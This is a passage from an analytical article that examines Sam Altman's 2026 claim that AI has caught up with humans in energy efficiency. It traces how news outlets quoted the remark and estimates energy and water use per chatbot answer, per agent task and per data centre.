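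The American Bazaar and Gusain took another figure from that report, which projected that the water drawn for cooling would triple by 2050. TechSpot printed a similar projection and attributed it only to water companies. These warnings probably all come from the one report rather than from independent sources. Xylem, a water technology company that helped produce the report, has a commercial interest in the subject.

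Gusain also showed readers how to estimate water use themselves, by multiplying the energy a response takes by 1.3 to 2 millilitres of water per watt-hour. She put a medium-length answer from GPT-5 at 19.3 Wh, which gives 25 to 39 millilitres, and one from the older GPT-4o at 1.75 Wh, which gives 2.3 to 3.5. She compared these with Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for Gemini. Nearly all of the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini comes from the energy figures, because Google's numbers work out at about 1.1 millilitres per watt-hour, not far below her range. The 19.3 Wh is some 80 times Google's figure for energy, and she attributed it only to "independent analyses".

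TechSpot considered the comparison especially contentious at a time when AI executives were warning of enormous job losses, and recalled that Altman himself had once said AI could wipe out whole categories of work. This plausibly explains some of the hostility, since a comparison of the energy that a person and a machine each use to answer a question sounds different to someone who expects to lose a job to the machine. Several Slashdot commenters made that connection.

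The Australian edition of the culture magazine Complex noted that Altman had given no citation for his claim that AI had caught up with humans in energy efficiency. The subheading of its article, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Defends AI’s Energy Costs*, said the claim "appears to be untrue". As evidence, the article cited a projection from MIT Technology Review that by 2028 AI could use as much electricity a year as 22% of American households. That projection concerns AI's total consumption and cannot show whether a chatbot or a person uses less energy to answer a question, so it does not support the subheading's claim.

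The Register, a British technology site known for its sarcasm, used the headline "Altman: You think AI is inefficient? Try raising a human". According to the digest Briefly's *Altman*, the article treated concern about AI's resource use as reasonable but sometimes overstated, and remarked that any estimate of the energy used over all of human history would be very large. Another digest, daily.dev's *Altman*, shows that the article also directed readers to an earlier Register piece about why data centres find it nearly impossible to stop using water. The digests disagree about what Altman argued. Briefly has him comparing the energy used for individual answers, while daily.dev has him claiming that training and running AI takes less energy than raising and educating a person.

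The German gaming site Mein-MMO's *AI consumes a lot of energy, but Sam Altman finds that unfair* contrasted Altman's remark with a warning from Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella that AI would lose public support if it wasted energy on useless things. Nadella's warning put the burden on AI companies to show that the energy is well spent, whereas Altman had faulted critics for measuring it badly.

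The main coverage from the Philippines, the Manila Times' *Altman defends artificial intelligence energy use compared to human training* (2026), came late and was more measured than most. It described a disagreement over method, in which one side counts the resources used by each extra prompt and the other counts the growth of the whole system, where rising demand can cancel out gains in efficiency. It also noted that Altman was speaking to heads of state and investors, not software developers. It presented the remark as an attempt to turn a conversation about environmental limits into one about building more power stations, and said people "widely" saw it this way, but did not name anyone who did.

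### What happened to the quotation

Three parts of Altman's answer matter most for judging him fairly: his full complaint about comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses for one answer, his concession that total energy use is a fair concern, and his proposal to compare a trained model's answer with a person's. The table shows which of these each report quoted or paraphrased. It also includes the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, which published *OpenAI CEO offers a truly bizarre comparison*.

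| Report | Full complaint | Concession on total energy | Answer compared with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American Bazaar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack of the Fanboy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex | Yes | In part | Only the conclusion |
| Gizmodo | No | Yes | No |
| Gusain (Firstpost) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Landymore (Futurism) | Yes | No | Only the conclusion |
| The Manila Times | Yes | Yes | No |
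| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | No | No | No |
| NDTV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outlook Business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez (Fortune) | No | Yes | Yes |
| TechSpot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tom's Hardware | Yes | In part | Only the conclusion |

Nine of the thirteen news reports included the concession that the clip had cut, so the press in general did not hide it. Even Attack of the Fanboy, which wrote of Silicon Valley's "deranged outlook on humanity", reported it properly. The press covered the other two parts of Altman's remarks less well.

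Landymore's article cut Altman's remarks in a way that changed their meaning. It quoted the passage about 100 billion people and went straight to Altman's conclusion that AI had probably caught up "measured that way". A reader would naturally take "that way" to mean counting all of human evolution, but Altman meant the energy needed to answer one question.

Some outlets that included all three parts of Altman's argument still misunderstood it. NDTV printed nearly the whole answer but told its readers that Altman thought raising a person for two decades took as much energy as training a model. Attack of the Fanboy reported that he had suggested a human takes far more energy to train than an AI.

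Some outlets also altered Altman's words while keeping them in quotation marks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East changed "like 20 years of life" to "about 20 years of life" and "get smart" to "become smart". Mein-MMO's English page, a machine translation, uses "become wise" instead. These small changes make an offhand answer in a rapid interview read like a prepared statement.

The Manila Times changed the substance of Altman's remark, reporting him as saying that producing a skilled person involves decades of "food, education, housing, transport and social infrastructure". Food is in the transcript, but housing and transport do not appear in any of the fuller quotations of his answer. Adding them makes his case look more thorough than it was, because a serious account of what it takes to raise a person would have to include heating, travel and schools, and Altman had mentioned only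 food.

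## Does the energy comparison hold?

Altman put a chatbot's answer at 0.34 Wh but gave no figure for a person's. A simple estimate is more favorable to his claim that AI has "probably" caught up than most press coverage was. If a question would take a person more than about a minute, a chatbot can probably answer it with less energy. But the person would use nearly as much energy in that time without answering the question.

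### Twenty years of food

A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies about 2.3 kilowatt-hours daily, the figure a Slashdot commenter used, or about 17 megawatt-hours over 20 years. The 50 gigajoules in the joke about the political ad equal about 14 megawatt-hours, which may be closer to the truth because small children eat less than adults.

Training a large model takes far more energy. People often put GPT-4 at about 50 gigawatt-hours, but OpenAI has not confirmed this and good sources for it are hard to find. Dataku's *AI energy consumption data* puts DeepSeek V3 at roughly 3 gigawatt-hours and GPT-4 at 16 times as much, which implies a similar number. Fifty gigawatt-hours is the energy in the food that about 2,900 people eat over 20 years.

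Epoch AI has published a better-documented estimate for a newer model, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It started from 246 million hours of use of Nvidia H100 chips, which each draw up to 700 watts. It multiplied by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by roughly three-quarters because the chips rarely run at full power. The result was 310 gigawatt-hours, or the energy in the food of about 18,000 people. This could be well off, because the chip-hours figure is based on vague public statements by xAI.

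It also covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, reports that final runs account for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers use for research and development. If xAI is similar, the whole effort behind Grok 4 used more energy than 70,000 people eat in 20 years.

But nobody grows up on food alone. Dividing America's total energy use by its population, with the figures Epoch AI cites, gives about 81 megawatt-hours per person per year, or 1.6 gigawatt-hours over 20 years. On that basis the final training of Grok 4 matches the upbringing of about 190 Americans, not 18,000. (This flatters the model a little, because the American total includes heat that power stations waste and the figure for Grok 4 does not.)

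Training a leading model takes much more energy than raising a person, but the model can answer millions of people.

### How long the person takes

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025), a paper on molecular motors. At that rate, 0.34 Wh would run the brain for 61 seconds. The whole body, on 2,000 kilocalories a day, averages 97 watts and uses 0.34 Wh in 13 seconds.

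The result of the comparison depends on the question. A person who takes two seconds to name the capital of Peru uses about 0.01 Wh of energy in the brain, or 0.05 Wh in the whole body, well below the chatbot's figure. A person who spends an hour drafting a letter uses 20 Wh in the brain, or 97 Wh in the whole body, about 60 and 285 times the chatbot's figure. Altman did not say which kind of question he meant.

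Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is reasonable for short text answers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives the same number for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modeled AI use at Australian universities and got an average of 0.26 Wh for general chat. Even at the top of Bahi's range, an answer uses only about as much energy as a person's brain does in three minutes, so the chatbot has to save the person only that much thinking time to match it.

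A few months before Altman spoke, *More than MACs* (2025) compared the energy people and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain spends about 6 joules on each word. (A joule is one watt for one second.) Models running on common data-centre chips used less. At 6 joules a word, Altman's 0.34 Wh, or 1,224 joules, is the energy a brain uses over about 200 spoken words.

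The paper's AI data came from a benchmark that, according to Bahi, measures only the graphics chips. Bahi multiplies such figures by 1.72 to cover the rest of the server and the cooling. On the other hand, talking is about the fastest way people produce words. At 300 words an hour, a common estimate for writing, the brain uses 240 joules per word.

The comparison depends more on what we count for the person than on any remaining uncertainty about the chatbot's energy use. If we count all the energy an average American uses, which works out at over 9,000 watts, that person uses 0.34 Wh in about an eighth of a second. This differs from the brain-only figure by a factor of more than 400, while the top of Bahi's range for a chat answer is about six times the bottom.

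### Three accounting boundaries

So far the comparison has left out preparation on both sides, as Altman proposed. To include training, you spread it over all the answers a model gives:

energy per answer = inference energy + training energy ÷ number of answers

ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and Garland and Heneghan cite data implying that each sent about 26 messages a week in 2025. At those rates, ChatGPT would handle about 1.35 trillion messages a year. If a model took as much energy to train as Grok 4 and then handled all of that traffic for a year, training would add 0.23 Wh to each answer, bringing the total to 0.57 Wh. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The close match is partly luck, because the two methods differ.

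The same formula applies to a person. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. Spreading 17 megawatt-hours of childhood food over those hours adds 212 Wh to each one, on top of the 97 Wh the body uses during that hour. The table shows how long a person can spend on an answer before using more energy than the chatbot.

| Accounting boundary | Chatbot, per answer | Person, per minute | Break-even time |
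|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, on both sides | 0.34 Wh | 1.6 Wh | 13 seconds |
| Upbringing counted, training left out | 0.34 Wh | 5.2 Wh | 4 seconds |
| Upbringing and training both counted | 0.57 Wh | 5.2 Wh | 7 seconds |

Critics accused Altman of using the comparison in the middle row. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* complained that his measure "hypocritically" counted a person's entire life but not the model's training. Like several other outlets, it missed that his final comparison left out both. TweakTown is right that the one-sided version would be unfair, but leaving out training makes little difference because its energy is spread over more than a trillion answers.

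Including training energy would make a large difference for a less popular model. With a hundredth of ChatGPT's traffic, the same training would add 23 Wh to each answer, and the break-even time in the last row would rise from 7 seconds to about four and a half minutes. Companies also replace their models often, sometimes within a year, which spreads the training energy over fewer answers. If Ostrovsky's figures are typical, counting all of a company's research as well as the final training run would at least quadruple the training energy per answer. For a model as heavily used as ChatGPT, that would still only raise the break-even time to about 15 seconds.

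### Reasoning models and agents

The energy comparison favors Altman most when it is limited to short chat answers. Newer models can write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and people increasingly use agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly. In January, a month before the remark, Couch (2026) pointed out in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that most of the discussion still concerned a "median query", and estimated that a median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used about 41 Wh.

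The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather later analyzed eight weeks of his own Claude Code records. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), he reports that 1,138 typed prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. His use, which he acknowledges is heavy, averaged 3 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the 2.3 kilowatt-hours in a day's food.

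*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimates that a long prompt used 1.8 Wh with GPT-4o and 39 Wh with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The next table gives the break-even times for answers and tasks like these, excluding the energy used to train the model or raise the person.

| Task | Energy | Break-even, brain only | Break-even, whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 13 seconds |
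| Reasoning answer (Garland and Heneghan) | 1.6 Wh | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Deep problem solving (Garland and Heneghan) | 5.5 Wh | 16 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Long prompt to o3 (*How Hungry is AI?*) | 39 Wh | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Median coding session (Couch) | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
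| Hausfather's median coding session | 600 Wh | 30 hours | 6 hours |

If an agent spends 150 Wh on a task that would have taken a programmer an eight-hour day, it uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain and about a fifth as much as the programmer's whole body. If the task would have taken an hour, the agent uses more energy than either. So Altman's claim is fairly well supported for chat, but the comparison is much closer for agents.

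The figures for agents are also the least certain. Bahi's 150 Wh relies on estimates by Couch and Hausfather, so it does not independently confirm either of them. Most of an agent's work is rereading what it has already read or written. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that this made up 94.8% of the tokens in its records of coding agents, and Hausfather found 96% in his. Rereading a stored token takes less energy than processing a new one, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth as much, because companies charge roughly a tenth as much for it. For the same work, the method in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* gave an energy estimate about 25 times as high as the EcoLogits calculator's.

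Agents also fail at some tasks. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues for totaling the energy used, including on failed attempts, and dividing it by the number of tasks done correctly. In its tests, the model Mistral Small 24B answered every task but got only 76% right. At that rate, 150 Wh per task becomes nearly 200 Wh per correct result. People also get things wrong, and none of the figures for people here are adjusted for that.

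### Earlier studies of people and AI

Altman's comparison was not new. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) had compared the carbon emissions of people and AI systems when writing a page and making a picture. Emissions depend on how power stations generate electricity as well as on how much people use, but the researchers had to settle the same questions about what to count.

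They applied the formula above to ChatGPT. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as 76 people get from food in 20 years, and emitted 552 tonnes of greenhouse gases. They assumed that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that it handled 10 million queries a day, which gave 1.84 grams of training emissions per query. They added 0.38 grams for running the model, based on an informal online estimate, for a total of about 2.2 grams. Training made up more than four-fifths of the total, mainly because they assumed far less traffic than ChatGPT has now.

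They assumed that a human writes 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine gives as Mark Twain's output and as typical of authors. An average American is responsible for about 15 tonnes of emissions a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, so a 250-word page came to about 1,400 grams, compared with 180 grams for an average Indian. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page. For illustrations, they found that AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less, assuming that a human takes 3.2 hours for each one. They got that time by dividing a typical price of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50.

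These ratios are higher than the printed figures suggest. Dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640 for ChatGPT and an American writer, but the article reports 1,100. For an Indian writer, the division gives about 80, but the article reports 130. The ratios may have been adjusted for the length of the answers. The discrepancy is too small to reverse the conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

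The study caused an argument in 2023, before its formal publication, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted one of its charts. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* quoted Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. The study had used her research on the model BLOOM, but she objected that you can't take a person's whole carbon footprint and "attribute that to their profession". She also rejected any comparison of people with objects, and noted that outsiders did not know how big GPT was, where it ran or how much energy it used.

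Her first objection is strong. Tomlinson and colleagues counted a model's training but not a writer's childhood, which favours the writer. But they also included in the writer's total an hour's share of all the driving, heating and shopping in an average American life, very little of which helps to write a page.

The study's comparison with computer use avoids this problem because it needs no assumptions about food, cars or childhood. It still favours AI: a laptop running while someone writes the page emits about 27 grams and a desktop computer about 72, or 12 and 33 times the study's figure for ChatGPT.

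Tomlinson also acknowledged that the result depends on what AI replaces. He told UC Irvine (2023) that AI does well against a human collaborator, but "if you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck". Many people use chatbots for tasks that a spell-checker or an ordinary web search could do, and for those tasks a human writer is the wrong comparison.

Later in 2024 Tomlinson worked on a second study, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, with colleagues including Shaolei Ren, whose estimates lay behind the bottle-of-water claim. The study left out the model's training and, for a fair comparison, the person's education. It estimated that Llama-3-70B used about 20 Wh to write a 500-word page, while an American would take 1 hour 40 minutes and use 850 Wh, about 44 times as much. The 850 Wh was the person's share of household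 electricity and included no food. Based on a share of all American energy use, the person's total would be about 860 times the model's. Based on household electricity in India, it would be only 3.4 times.

The result is much closer when human energy use is measured by food instead of household electricity. In an hour and 40 minutes, a body uses about 160 Wh, eight times what Llama used, and a brain uses 33 Wh, less than twice what Llama used. Newer models have widened the gap again. Bahi estimates that a longer chat answer uses 2.3 Wh. But Ren and colleagues warned that bigger models might come to use more energy than human workers, especially in India, where Altman was speaking when he said that AI had probably caught up.

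### People eat anyway

All these comparisons count energy that a person would use whether or not they were asked the question. A Slashdot commenter called raising people a "committed cost", because people will go on having children whatever AI companies do, while training another model is a choice. Another commenter pointed out that workers who lose their jobs to AI still need food and water.

The most serious objection to Altman's argument is that a person who answers a question uses almost no additional energy, because a brain uses about 20 watts whether it is working on a problem or resting. Nearly all of the chatbot's 0.34 Wh is additional. By this measure, the person uses less energy however long the answer takes, so AI has not caught up with people and cannot.

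Ren and colleagues had defended counting more than the energy a worker spends on the task itself. They argued that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life" and pays a salary that supports the whole of it, not just the calories burned in typing. This is a sensible way to divide up energy that a society already uses, and a company might want to know its share. But it does not show whether total energy use goes up or down when a chatbot does the work, because the employee goes on living and using energy after the company stops paying for those hours.

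A better reply is that office work does use additional energy, mostly through computers. A 75-watt laptop uses 0.34 Wh in 16 seconds, and a 200-watt desktop uses that much in 6 seconds. If a chatbot saves someone ten minutes at a laptop, and the laptop is off for those ten minutes, the chatbot uses 0.34 Wh and saves about 12 Wh, without counting the person's food.

It is unclear how often using AI reduces the time a laptop runs, since someone who finishes early will probably start on something else with it still running. The person also has to type the question and read the answer. Tomlinson and colleagues noted that, by their own method, a minute spent writing the query had about 15 times the footprint of the AI's answer. They also acknowledged that people might use their freed time in ways that cause new environmental harm. The margin for saving energy is smaller with agents, since 150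 Wh would run the laptop for two hours.

Altman is probably right about how much energy flows through a person and a chatbot while each produces a typical written answer. His comparison doesn't help determine whether using the chatbot reduces the world's energy use, which depends more on how long computers are switched on than on what people eat.

### What a model inherits from people

Tom's Hardware objected that AI also depends on human evolution and culture, and part of that dependence can be roughly quantified. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, most of which people wrote. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. Writing them at 300 words an hour would take 2.5 billion hours, during which the writers' bodies would use about 240 gigawatt-hours of energy from food. For each trillion tokens, that is more than three-quarters of the electricity that Epoch AI estimated for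 training Grok 4.

This is only a rough guide, because training data includes many copies and some machine-generated text, and people write emails and forum posts much faster than books. But it suggests that a full account of the energy used to produce a large model would include at least as much from the people who wrote its training data as from its chips.

It seems right not to count the writers' energy against AI, because nobody wrote those words for the model and the writers would have eaten and written anyway. This is the same argument as the one about committed energy use. Anyone who leaves out the writers' food for this reason, including Altman, should also leave out the food of a person answering a question.

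Evolution is even less useful as an input. Feeding each of Altman's 100 billion people for twenty years would take about 1.7 million terawatt-hours, roughly 60 times the world's annual electricity use. That estimate is far too high because so many of them died as children. There is no sensible way to decide what share of that energy belongs to one answer, so the only workable choice is to leave evolution out of both sides of the comparison.

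### Efficiency per answer and the total

If Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is right for every chat answer, ChatGPT's 1.35 trillion messages a year would use about 460 gigawatt-hours. According to Ostrovsky, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. Even ten gigawatts, running all year, would come to about 88,000 gigawatt-hours, so ChatGPT's messages would account for at most about half a percent of the total. The rest goes to training, research, agents, images, video and other companies' services.

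Garland and Heneghan found that the most demanding tenth of requests used about 60% of the energy in their model, so the mean request used 0.8 Wh while the median used 0.3 Wh. Agents also make many calls that the user never sees. A university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of messages its students typed would underestimate its AI electricity use by a factor of about 3.4, or about 15 in the model's most intensive scenario for 2030.

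The amounts were still modest in 2026. The estimate for a university with 20,000 students was 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, about the energy in the food one person eats in 20 years. Per student, that is well under the energy in a day's food. In the intensive scenario for 2030, the university's total rises to 287 megawatt-hours a year.

AI's total energy use has kept growing despite better efficiency. Hausfather notes in Skeptical Science that AI chips have become about 150 times as energy-efficient since 2016, and says that if this were going to reduce AI's energy use, it would have done so by now. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes the same argument about the price of AI output, which it says has fallen about tenfold a year while demand has grown even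 faster. Willison quotes an everyday example, a fast-food restaurant that replaced its paper menu poster with a row of efficient screens.

A growing total does not make Altman's claim about single answers false. The extra use may also be worth more to people than the energy it takes. But the total depends on what people do with AI as well as on how efficiently it runs. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average demand is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ten short questions per person per day would take about a seventh of that output. One agent task per person per day would take the output of more than six reactors, even if every agent used less energy than a person doing the same job.

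## Environmental objections to the remark

Most environmental critics objected to the total carbon dioxide AI adds and cared little whether a chatbot or a person uses less energy to answer a question. Altman had already conceded that worry about AI's total energy use was fair. The two sides disagreed more directly about water use, a concern he dismissed outright. Critics also complained that outsiders could not check his figures.

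### Who was replying to Altman

Mike Weinstein of Southern New Hampshire University answered Altman by citing OpenAI's finding that 70% of ChatGPT messages were not for work. This matters for the comparison with people because a chatbot can save someone effort only on a task they would otherwise have done. Someone who chats with it to pass the time has used more electricity without saving any effort. But non-work messages also include questions about homework or a rash, so the 70% figure does not measure waste.

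In the Atlantic essay that Kritik Bakis reprinted, Matteo Wong also replied to the remark. He asked OpenAI about it and got no response.

Reporters quoted two older statements alongside Altman's words, and readers could easily have mistaken them for replies. One came from Noman Bashir, who studies the climate impact of computing at MIT. "The demand for new data centers cannot be met in a sustainable way," he said in MIT News' *Explained*, published on 17 January 2025. He argued that companies were building data centers so fast that most of the power had to come from fossil fuels.

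In a letter to Congress dated 8 December 2025, about ten weeks before the remark, more than 230 groups asked for a halt to the approval and construction of new data centres in the United States until the country had adequate regulations. Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US both signed the letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). The signatories complained about electricity prices and lost jobs as well as pollution.

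None of the best-known environmental groups seems to have responded to the remark itself. The closest to a reply is Food & Water Watch's *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to “Keep People First”* (2026), a 6 April statement about an OpenAI policy paper that called for immediate curbs on the AI industry's growth. The organised campaign against data centres was well under way before Altman spoke, and there is little sign that his comparison changed the campaigners' demands.

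### Gas turbines and total emissions

Wong argued that the real concern with AI is its contribution to climate change, not the resources it demands. He wrote that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is at levels not seen for millions of years because of modern society and machines like the gas turbines that OpenAI was installing at its Stargate data centres, not because of the evolution of 117 billion people.

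This is a good reply to the part of the remark about food and ancestors. The carbon in food was in the air until a plant absorbed it, usually within the past year or so, while the carbon in natural gas had been underground for millions of years. Modern farming causes plenty of emissions, but a watt-hour of food and a watt-hour from a gas turbine still affect the climate differently, and Altman treats them alike in his comparison.

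Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build very large data centres. Its flagship site is in Abilene, Texas. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom that covers climate policy, found that the developers had built ten gas turbines there, with a capacity of 360 megawatts, and 62 diesel generators. Texas allows them to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The developers have applied to add 41 turbines.

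Crusoe, the company building the site, told Floodlight that the turbines would only provide backup power, although the permits allow continuous use. The permitted 1.6 million tons is roughly what the turbines would emit if they ran all year. At 360 megawatts, they would generate about 3,150 gigawatt-hours, which works out at half a ton per megawatt-hour, a normal rate for gas turbines. If Crusoe keeps them for emergencies, they will emit a small fraction of that, but the data centre will then draw its power from the Texas grid, which also burns a lot of gas.

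Those 3,150 gigawatt-hours are almost seven times what all of ChatGPT's messages would use in a year at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each. Even if he is right about the energy per answer, the people of Abilene can learn almost nothing about the power plant from that figure.

Wong wrote that other data centres were also building private gas plants, which together could power dozens of major American cities and emit as much as those cities do. Floodlight reported that nearly 60 American data centres have plans for their own gas plants, according to the research firm Cleanview, and that the permits for nine such plants in Texas would allow more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Permits are upper limits, and some of these plants may never open, but even at half the permitted amount the nine would emit more than most countries.

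Wong also mentioned coal plants that are staying open longer to supply data centres. Coal may be a shorter-lived problem than gas. *Watering the New Economy* (2026), Xylem's January report with Global Water Intelligence that Fortune drew on, forecasts that data centres' use of coal power will fall by 2030 while their use of gas power rises by 127%.

Estimates of how dirty AI's electricity is now depend partly on accounting. The groups that signed the December letter put the fossil share of American data centres' electricity at 56%. Technology companies often sign long contracts with wind and solar farms and count that power as their own, even when the electricity reaching their buildings comes from a nearby gas plant. Xylem gives companies credit for these contracts, reasoning that they pay for renewable plants to be built. That seems fair when the plants would not otherwise exist. But Bashir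 was talking about new demand, and evidence from Texas supports him. More than 80 gigawatts of gas plants are in development there, about half of it exclusively for data centres.

### Clean power, or waiting for it

eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’* took Altman's call for nuclear, wind and solar power as an appeal to governments and companies to invest faster. If they did, most of Wong's objection would eventually go away, because it concerns emissions and not energy as such. It would do less for the signatories of the December letter, since a data centre that runs on solar power can still push up its neighbours' bills.

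Altman assumed that AI would keep growing and that the power supply should catch up. "Another option would be for the AI industry to wait," Wong wrote. Nuclear plants usually take far longer to build than data centres, so data centres that are finished first need another source of power. At OpenAI's flagship site, the developers installed gas turbines. OpenAI was not delaying its own construction until clean power was available, though Altman's call for clean power may well have been sincere.

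Delaying the use of AI would also delay its benefits, which matters if those benefits are worthwhile. Altman did not make that argument in his answer about energy, but other technology companies have often claimed that AI will help solve climate change. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) collected the most prominent of these claims and checked the evidence for each. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing.

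Most of the claims concerned older and narrower kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images, which need far less energy than chatbots. Ketan Joshi, an analyst who has worked for renewable energy companies, found no case of a consumer tool like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot cutting emissions by a substantial and verifiable amount. He said the industry habitually presents the two kinds of AI as one, which he called a "bait-and-switch".

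Joshi's report appeared the same month as the remark but was not a reply to it. It covers what companies chose to claim, so it cannot rule out benefits that nobody has measured, and people use chatbots for reasons other than cutting emissions. But a company that defends its energy use by promising climate benefits should be able to show some, and on Joshi's evidence, chatbot makers could not yet do so.

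### Was the water problem "totally fake"?

Altman was far less conciliatory about water. TechRadar quotes him dismissing claims of high water use as "totally fake" shortly before he mentioned the figure of 17 gallons per query.

Altman was right to reject the claim that a query uses 17 gallons of water. Xylem estimates that half an hour of intensive AI use takes 616 millilitres, including water used by power stations and chip factories as well as for cooling. At that rate, 17 gallons would last about 52 hours. The estimate assumes 32.5 Wh of electricity per half hour, so a query using 0.34 Wh would take roughly 6.4 millilitres, a ten-thousandth of 17 gallons. Power stations and factories return most of that water to rivers or the sea. Only about 9%, or some 0.6 millilitres per query, is not returned.

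Xylem has a commercial interest in water, so it has no obvious reason to play the problem down. Yet it attributes about 7 litres of water per half hour to the user's own phone or computer, over ten times as much as it attributes to the AI.

But Altman defended OpenAI only on cooling, and cooling is the smallest part of Xylem's total. Of the 616 millilitres, power stations take 458 and data-centre cooling takes 28, which leaves about 130 for making the chips. Cooling looks more important if only the water that is lost counts, because evaporated water does not come back. On that basis Xylem attributes 54% of data centres' water consumption in 2025 to their power supply and the rest to cooling. (This leaves out the chips.)

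Xylem's figure for cooling alone works out to about 0.29 millilitres of water for a 0.34 Wh query, close to the 0.32 millilitres Altman published in June 2025. The similarity suggests that his number covered cooling but not power stations or chip factories, which was one of the questions David Mytton could not answer at the time. It could also be a coincidence, since Xylem's estimate is an industry-wide average.

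If OpenAI's data centres no longer evaporate water, it is also unclear what was using the third of a millilitre per query that Altman cited in June, eight months earlier. The company may have changed its cooling in between, or he may have been speaking loosely in New Delhi. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported him as saying that the data centres had "largely" moved away from evaporative cooling, which is more cautious than the "we don't do that" quoted by TechRadar. Microsoft, whose data centres have run much of OpenAI's computing, has a design that uses no water for cooling, but only some of its installations have it, according to Xylem.

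Either way, the amount is small. At Altman's June figure, ChatGPT's messages would use about 115 million gallons of water a year, which is about what Abilene uses in a little over five days.

Several news reports used the industry's average to cast doubt on Altman's claim about cooling. But the 56% that Fortune cited from Xylem's report is a share of capacity, so large data centres count for more than small ones, and it is not specific to OpenAI. It also includes systems that evaporate water for only 5% to 20% of the year, on the hottest days. Averaged over a year, these systems often use less than 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, while a cooling tower in constant use needs about 2.75. Bashir's estimate of 2 litres per kilowatt-hour fits the towers but is much too high for many newer data centres.

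Abilene is the best-documented example of what OpenAI uses instead. Filling its closed-loop system takes 8 million gallons. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the city uses 22 million gallons a day, so the fill is less than nine hours' supply. Jeremiah Bihl of the city's water utility called it minimal. He also said that the system would need topping up, though he could not say how much or how often, and that workers would occasionally have to drain and refill it. Altman's claim holds up fairly well here, though the size of the top-ups is still unknown.

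The usual alternative to evaporative cooling, however, is a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. The Information explains that switching to chillers moves part of the water problem to the power stations. Chillers also use the most electricity on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is already short of power.

Not all of the clean power that Altman wants would reduce water use. Wind and solar farms need almost no water, but by Xylem's figures a nuclear plant draws about five times as much per unit of electricity as a gas plant. The nuclear plant returns 96% of what it draws, so it loses only about twice as much as the gas plant. Replacing gas with nuclear power would therefore cut a country's emissions but increase its water use.

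Averages also don't show where the water comes from. Data centres, chip factories and the power stations that supply them account for only 3.7% of the water that industry draws worldwide, but 40% of data centres are in places where water is already scarce. The Houston Advanced Research Center estimates their share of Texas's water at 0.4% in 2025 and up to 2.7% by 2030. Margaret Cook, who studies the question at the center, told The Texas Tribune that this might not feel like much statewide but could overwhelm a small town.

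Altman's phrase "totally fake" is therefore accurate for the claim he quoted, but not for water use in general. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, thought his statements lacked nuance, but added that he was not alone in this and that it might be impossible to give a single figure per query.

### Who had to disclose what

Many of these uncertainties exist because the companies do not publish the figures. Gizmodo said that no regulations required data centres to disclose their water and energy use, and Ammon News made the same claim about technology companies generally. The claim was wrong if applied worldwide in February 2026.

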